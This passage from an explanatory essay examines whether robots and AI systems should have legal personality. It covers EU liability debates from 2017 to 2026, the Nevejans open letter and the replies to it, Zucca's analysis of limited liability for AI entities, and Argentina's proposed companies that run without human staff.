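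The staff paper concentrates on which human or company should pay. It notes that some national rules release from liability a person who took every reasonable care, so the owner of a well-maintained robot might not be liable even though the robot had caused harm by itself. Strict liability would avoid that result, but an owner who paid would still have to prove a defect to recover the money from the manufacturer. The paper also raises the possibility of compulsory insurance like that for cars, so that an insurer would pay the victim and then decide whether to pursue the manufacturer.

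The promised experts rejected legal personality the following year. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wrote that it was unnecessary because existing persons or bodies can and should answer for the harm. The group found that existing law gave victims at least basic protection, but that new technology could make some justified claims too difficult or expensive.

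The experts' remedies cover the pedestrian's case almost exactly. Anyone who operates a technology that carries an increased risk for others, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces, would be strictly liable. If both the courier company and a software provider operated the robot, the one with more control over the risk would be liable. A producer would be liable for defects that appeared after the sale as long as it still controlled the updates, which would help when a robot had learned dangerous behavior. If the robot kept no log of what it did, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume the facts that the missing data should have proved. The experts also kept two of Parliament's ideas, compulsory insurance for serious risks and compensation funds for victims who cannot collect what they are owed. The group was independent, and its report did not bind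 the Commission.

In February 2020, the European Commission published its own report on safety and liability, alongside a white paper on AI, and offered its suggestions for discussion.

Parliament abandoned the idea in October 2020. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Members faced much the same difficulty as in 2017, that it may be impossible to trace a harmful act to a particular human decision, but this time they concluded that the law could hold those who create, maintain or control the risk liable without tracing the act. The vote was 626 in favour and 25 against, with 40 abstentions.

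The 2020 resolution proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems and compared an operator to the owner of a car. If there were several operators, the victim could claim the whole sum from any of them, and they would divide the cost among themselves. This is easier for a pedestrian than the experts' version, which requires someone to establish who had more control. The new rules would also have covered virtual activity, so software would no longer have needed a physical body to be covered. But strict liability would have applied only to systems on a high-risk list, which might not have included a slow pavement robot.

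The Commission did not adopt that plan. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in court, but withdrew it in 2025, before Parliament and the Council had agreed on it. The lasting reform is the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which expressly treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it was defective. The pedestrian hit by the fast-cornering robot will therefore have a stronger claim against the manufacturer. A claim against the courier company still depends on national law, because the directive does not make operators strictly liable. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and robots already on the market by then remain under the 1985 rules.

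## The 2018 open letter and the points in dispute

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, who taught law at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter asking the European Commission not to create electronic persons. The Commission was preparing its first communication on artificial intelligence. Nevejans explained in her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), that she feared the communication might include legal personality for autonomous robots.

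More than 100 people had signed when she sent out that call. In mid-April, *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) reported 156 signatories from 14 countries, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. By 8 June there were 257, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). The blog post's author signed after attending a seminar on the subject at Utrecht University.

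Nevejans had already reviewed Delvaux's draft in a study commissioned by the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016). She finished it in October 2016, about three months before the committee voted. In it she called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate", though she welcomed the plan for special liability rules. The committee kept electronic persons on its list despite her advice.

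### The letter's arguments

On technical grounds, the signatories argued that Parliament had relied on a false claim that nobody could prove liability for damage done by self-learning robots. They thought its members had overestimated even the most advanced robots, misunderstood what self-learning and unpredictability involve, and taken their picture of robots from science fiction and sensational press announcements. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who signed the letter, gave Delcker the example of Sophia, a humanoid show robot that had received Saudi citizenship and a United Nations title. He said that lawmakers believe in such a machine when they see it because they are not engineers.

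This argument was reasonable in 2018, but it depends on the state of the technology. Delcker wrote at the time that the best systems excelled at a single narrow task, such as playing Go. General-purpose language models have since made that untrue.

The legal argument does not depend on what robots can do. In the full text, which appears in translation in UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories considered three models for a robot's legal status and rejected each of them:

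- On the model of the natural person, meaning a human being, the robot would hold human rights such as dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship. The signatories thought this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.
- On the model of the company, there would have to be human beings behind the robot to represent and direct it, and they wrote that a robot has none.
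- A trust is an arrangement in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories found it too complex, and it would still need a human trustee while leaving the liability question open.

The objection about human rights is the weakest of the three, because Parliament had not proposed to give robots any. Nevejans asked in her study whether a care robot might demand a salary or a farm robot take leave, but she was writing about the 2016 draft, and the committee later removed that draft's reference to robots' rights. Companies can owe damages without having dignity or citizenship. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that the argument was circular because it claimed, in effect, that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights.

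Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, objected that the list of models was incomplete. His *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018) distinguishes legal persons from what he calls accountable agents, which can create rights and obligations in business without being persons. His example is the Roman *peculium*, a sum of money or property that the head of a household gave to an enslaved person or a son to trade with. The arrangement kept their deals from ruining the head of the household and gave trading partners a fund to claim against.

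The *peculium* is closer to the Grishin draft than any of the letter's three models is, because the draft limits the owner's liability to the property handed over to the robot. It also supports the signatories in one respect, since there is less reason to make a robot a person if it can have a fund and make contracts without becoming one.

### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux answered in a press release on 13 April 2018, which Hansens reported in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. She denied that Parliament had ever meant to give robots human rights and said it had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She preferred to place liability on whoever was best placed to prevent the risk, an approach the resolution also mentions. She accused the experts of reading only part of her report, which surprised her because some of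 them had contributed to the preparatory work. Hansens does not name those contributors, but the description fits Nevejans.

Paragraph 59 supports Delvaux on the main point. It requested a study of six options, so Nevejans overstated it when she told potential signatories that Parliament was "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots". But Delvaux had put electronic persons on the list herself, in stronger terms than Parliament finally adopted. She told Delcker that she had mainly wanted to start a public debate, and that it might end with the conclusion that the status was a bad idea.

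It is hard to tell how much the letter achieved. The Commission's communication of 25 April 2018 left out electronic persons, but it came only about two weeks after the letter became public, and the Commission may have decided earlier. The EU may also have lacked the power to grant robots legal personality, a doubt Sybe de Vries raised at the Utrecht seminar, according to RENFORCE Blog. Its power to harmonise national laws for the internal market was a possible basis, but introducing an entirely new civil law regime would have been difficult.

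### Is there a liability gap?

Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that the current model, which holds the manufacturer, the owner or both liable, would become defunct once robots were fully autonomous. According to Pagallo, when harm results from the accumulated actions of many people and computers, it can be extremely hard to determine what each one was responsible for, and sometimes nobody is held to account.

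Kate Darling, a specialist in robot ethics who did not sign the letter, responded to this kind of argument by telling Gizmodo that a cat makes autonomous decisions too, but we do not hold it legally responsible. She is right that unpredictable behaviour need not leave a gap in liability, because the law can make the keeper pay. The comparison is less useful for deciding which of several companies is liable, since a cat has no manufacturer or software supplier.

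In her study, Nevejans proposed that the designer or producer be liable for errors in design or production, and the user or owner for damage that a robot causes in use or while it is still learning. If someone had added an application to a robot with open-source software, the application's programmer would be liable for any damage it caused. Under this scheme, the courier company would probably be liable for the robot that learned to take corners too fast, because the robot picked up the habit on its deliveries. The company could still argue that a learning method that produces such habits is a design error.

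Nevejans also conceded that liability law might be harder to apply when the damage is hard to trace to human error, particularly if the robot learns by itself. This does not contradict the letter, in which she denied only that liability would be impossible to prove. Delcker reported that the signatories considered existing civil law sufficient, but they did not go that far in the letter. They asked the EU for a new legal framework centered on protecting users and third parties.

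The two sides were therefore closer than the newspaper coverage suggested. Both expected some claims to be difficult, and the Commission's expert group found the same in 2019. Court and insurance records could show how many people injured by robots go without compensation because they cannot prove fault or a defect, and whether this happens less often in countries with strict liability. Even if the number is large, it would be at least as good a reason to adopt strict liability as to create electronic persons.

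### Would makers and owners escape?

Nevejans told Delcker that legal personality would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Sharkey called the Parliament's position a slimy way for manufacturers to get out of their responsibility. Pagallo discusses the related worry that the robot's account may be empty by the time a victim makes a claim, and that a court cannot send a robot to prison for fraudulent insolvency.

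Supporters of the status answer that it would add a source of compensation. Lucchetti compared it to the status of companies, and advocates suggested compulsory insurance paid for from the robot's earnings. They can also point to safeguards in both texts, such as the Grishin draft's exception for dangerous activities and Parliament's protection of personal injury claims. But Nevejans had pointed out that insurance does not require a new legal person. She thought an insurance scheme, perhaps with a compensation fund, would serve victims far better than legal personality.

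The most detailed recent analysis, by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, supports the critics. It examines the incentives that limited liability would create for AI entities (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Zucca first argues that such entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them and put very little money in each.

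Suppose the courier company has twenty robots and 400,000 euros, and one robot causes an injury with damages of 100,000 euros. If the company is liable, the victim recovers everything. If each robot is a separate legal person with 20,000 euros, and the company is not liable beyond that, the victim recovers 20,000 euros while the other nineteen robots keep 380,000. Setting a minimum sum for each entity does not solve this, according to Zucca, and even entities that each hold a few robots preserve most of the protection from liability.

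A company can already do something similar with subsidiaries, which is why Uvarkin thought the new status unnecessary. But if a robot-agent's main practical advantage is that it is cheaper than a subsidiary, that also makes it easier to leave victims unpaid.

Zucca also points out that many AI entities run on the same underlying model. If a faulty update makes all twenty robots take corners too fast and each injures someone, the claims come to 2 million euros. The company's full 400,000 euros would cover only a fifth of that. Pooling money works when accidents are independent, but a shared defect can cause many at once. The developer is then best able to prevent the harm, but Zucca finds that it bears only a small fraction of the cost under current rules.

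Zucca compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender sells its loans and passes on most of the risk that borrowers will default. Regulators make the lender keep at least 5 per cent of that risk. Zucca concludes that for AI entities, the developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the firms using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe how carefully the developer works on safety, it would have to bear all the harm caused by defects in its model.

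His third point is that a firm can find it saves no capital by preventing a failure of the whole fleet. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5 per cent standard, which requires enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred. If a failure of the whole fleet is likely only once in five hundred years, a firm can meet the standard without setting anything aside for it.

Zucca would accept limited liability for AI entities if the law added together the liabilities of entities under common control, made developers liable for defects in their models and required them to hold capital to pay. He would judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

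The Grishin draft meets these conditions only in part. It can make the developer liable but does not require the developer to hold any capital, and it does not combine the liabilities of robots with the same owner. The exception for dangerous activities would protect the pedestrian from the division into twenty pools if the possessor had money, but it would not protect the battery supplier. The Parliament's fund would handle divided ownership better because it pools contributions from many firms. A separate fund for each category of robot would be more exposed to a shared defect, because robots in the same category are more likely to run the same software.

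Whether makers and owners would escape liability this way depends mainly on whether the robot would be liable instead of them or alongside them. If they remained fully liable, the critics' objection would fail, but it is unclear what the victim would then gain from the robot's legal personality.

### Can a legal person exist without humans behind it?

In her 2016 study, Nevejans presented supporters of electronic persons with a dilemma. If a human being stands behind the robot, that human is the real legal actor and the robot's legal personality is a needless complication. If nobody does, a machine without consciousness or a will of its own would have to act in law by itself, which she thought impossible and likely to remain so for a long time.

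The first half of the dilemma would also count against companies. Human beings stand behind every company, yet a company's separate property has a purpose. A robot's separate property could be useful in the same way, at least to those who trade with the robot.

The second half is stronger. Pagallo lists legal persons that are not made up of humans, such as the Whanganui river and Te Urewera, a former national park, in New Zealand. But people act for the river, as a guardian does for the Hindu idol that Gadzhiev and Voynikanis cite. None of these legal persons makes its own contracts without a human to represent it.

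Technology has weakened one part of Nevejans's case. Pagallo noted in 2018 that machines could already send bids, negotiate deals and execute contracts. A program can therefore do much of what a company's managers do. But courts cannot yet punish a program in any way that matters to it, and they still need a human being to explain a decision or obey an order.

The signatories' objection to the company model applies most strongly to the electronic person, because Parliament did not specify who would represent it, though Delvaux told Delcker that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it. The objection applies much less to the robot-agent, which has a possessor to manage it and an owner to represent it in court. A machine takes the manager's place only when one robot-agent possesses another, and the owner still represents the possessed robot-agent in court.

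### Argentina's companies without staff

Argentina's government has come closest to testing these two disputes in legislation. In May 2026 President Javier Milei submitted a bill for a new category of AI-operated business, as PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports. The bill is part of a reform that would replace the company law in force since 1972.

*Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (Pessarini, 2026) describes two relevant forms of company in the bill. An "automated company" needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, relies on a software protocol for its governance and operation. In both cases the legal person is the company, not the AI system that runs it. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the companies regulator, made this distinction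 in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), saying that AI was not yet a subject of law in Argentina. He proposed giving AI legal personality to regulate it.

Human shareholders would be optional, but according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, even the most autonomous form needs a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter, who is liable without limit for the company's obligations at formation. The need for a representative supports the signatories on the third dispute, since a government that set out to allow companies without people still found it needed one. The promoter's liability gives creditors only partial protection. On Stanciuc's description, it is doubtful whether the promoter would have to pay a pedestrian whom the company's robot injured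 two years after formation.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the plan in the Senate on 24 June. He saw no reason to think that such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

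In August the government made a concession. *Reformar las reformas* (El Día, 2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, announced that the bill would require a responsible party for every automated company. The newspaper concluded that this ruled out companies with no human participation. Bullrich's explanation leaves some doubt, because she spoke of responsible individuals but also said that the company's management would need at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. If that legal person can be another company, its owners could give it very little money, and victims would face the problem that Zucca describes.

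On 27 September the bill was still in committee, and experts Pessarini interviewed were calling it a leap into the void. It is too early to tell from the bill how often such companies would leave debts unpaid.

### Laws against AI personhood

The US states of Idaho and Utah have instead passed laws, in 2022 and 2024 respectively, that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and features of the natural environment. Neither state could therefore give a river the legal status that the Whanganui has unless its legislature changed the law.

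These bans prevent an AI system from becoming a legal person, but they do not determine who pays when it injures someone or stop anyone from letting software run an ordinary company. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, notes that some scholars already consider limited liability companies flexible enough to give programs and robots a legal status.

Opinion on such bans was still divided in 2026. Hoel and Aguirre argued against AI personhood in November, while Alexander and Caviola have argued that bans are premature. Even in 2018, some people who opposed giving robots personhood then did not want to rule it out permanently. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Gizmodo that the machines of that time were almost certainly too simple to merit personhood, but that later ones might merit it. He thought those machines would need a different form of personhood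 from ours, because their makers can produce any number of copies.
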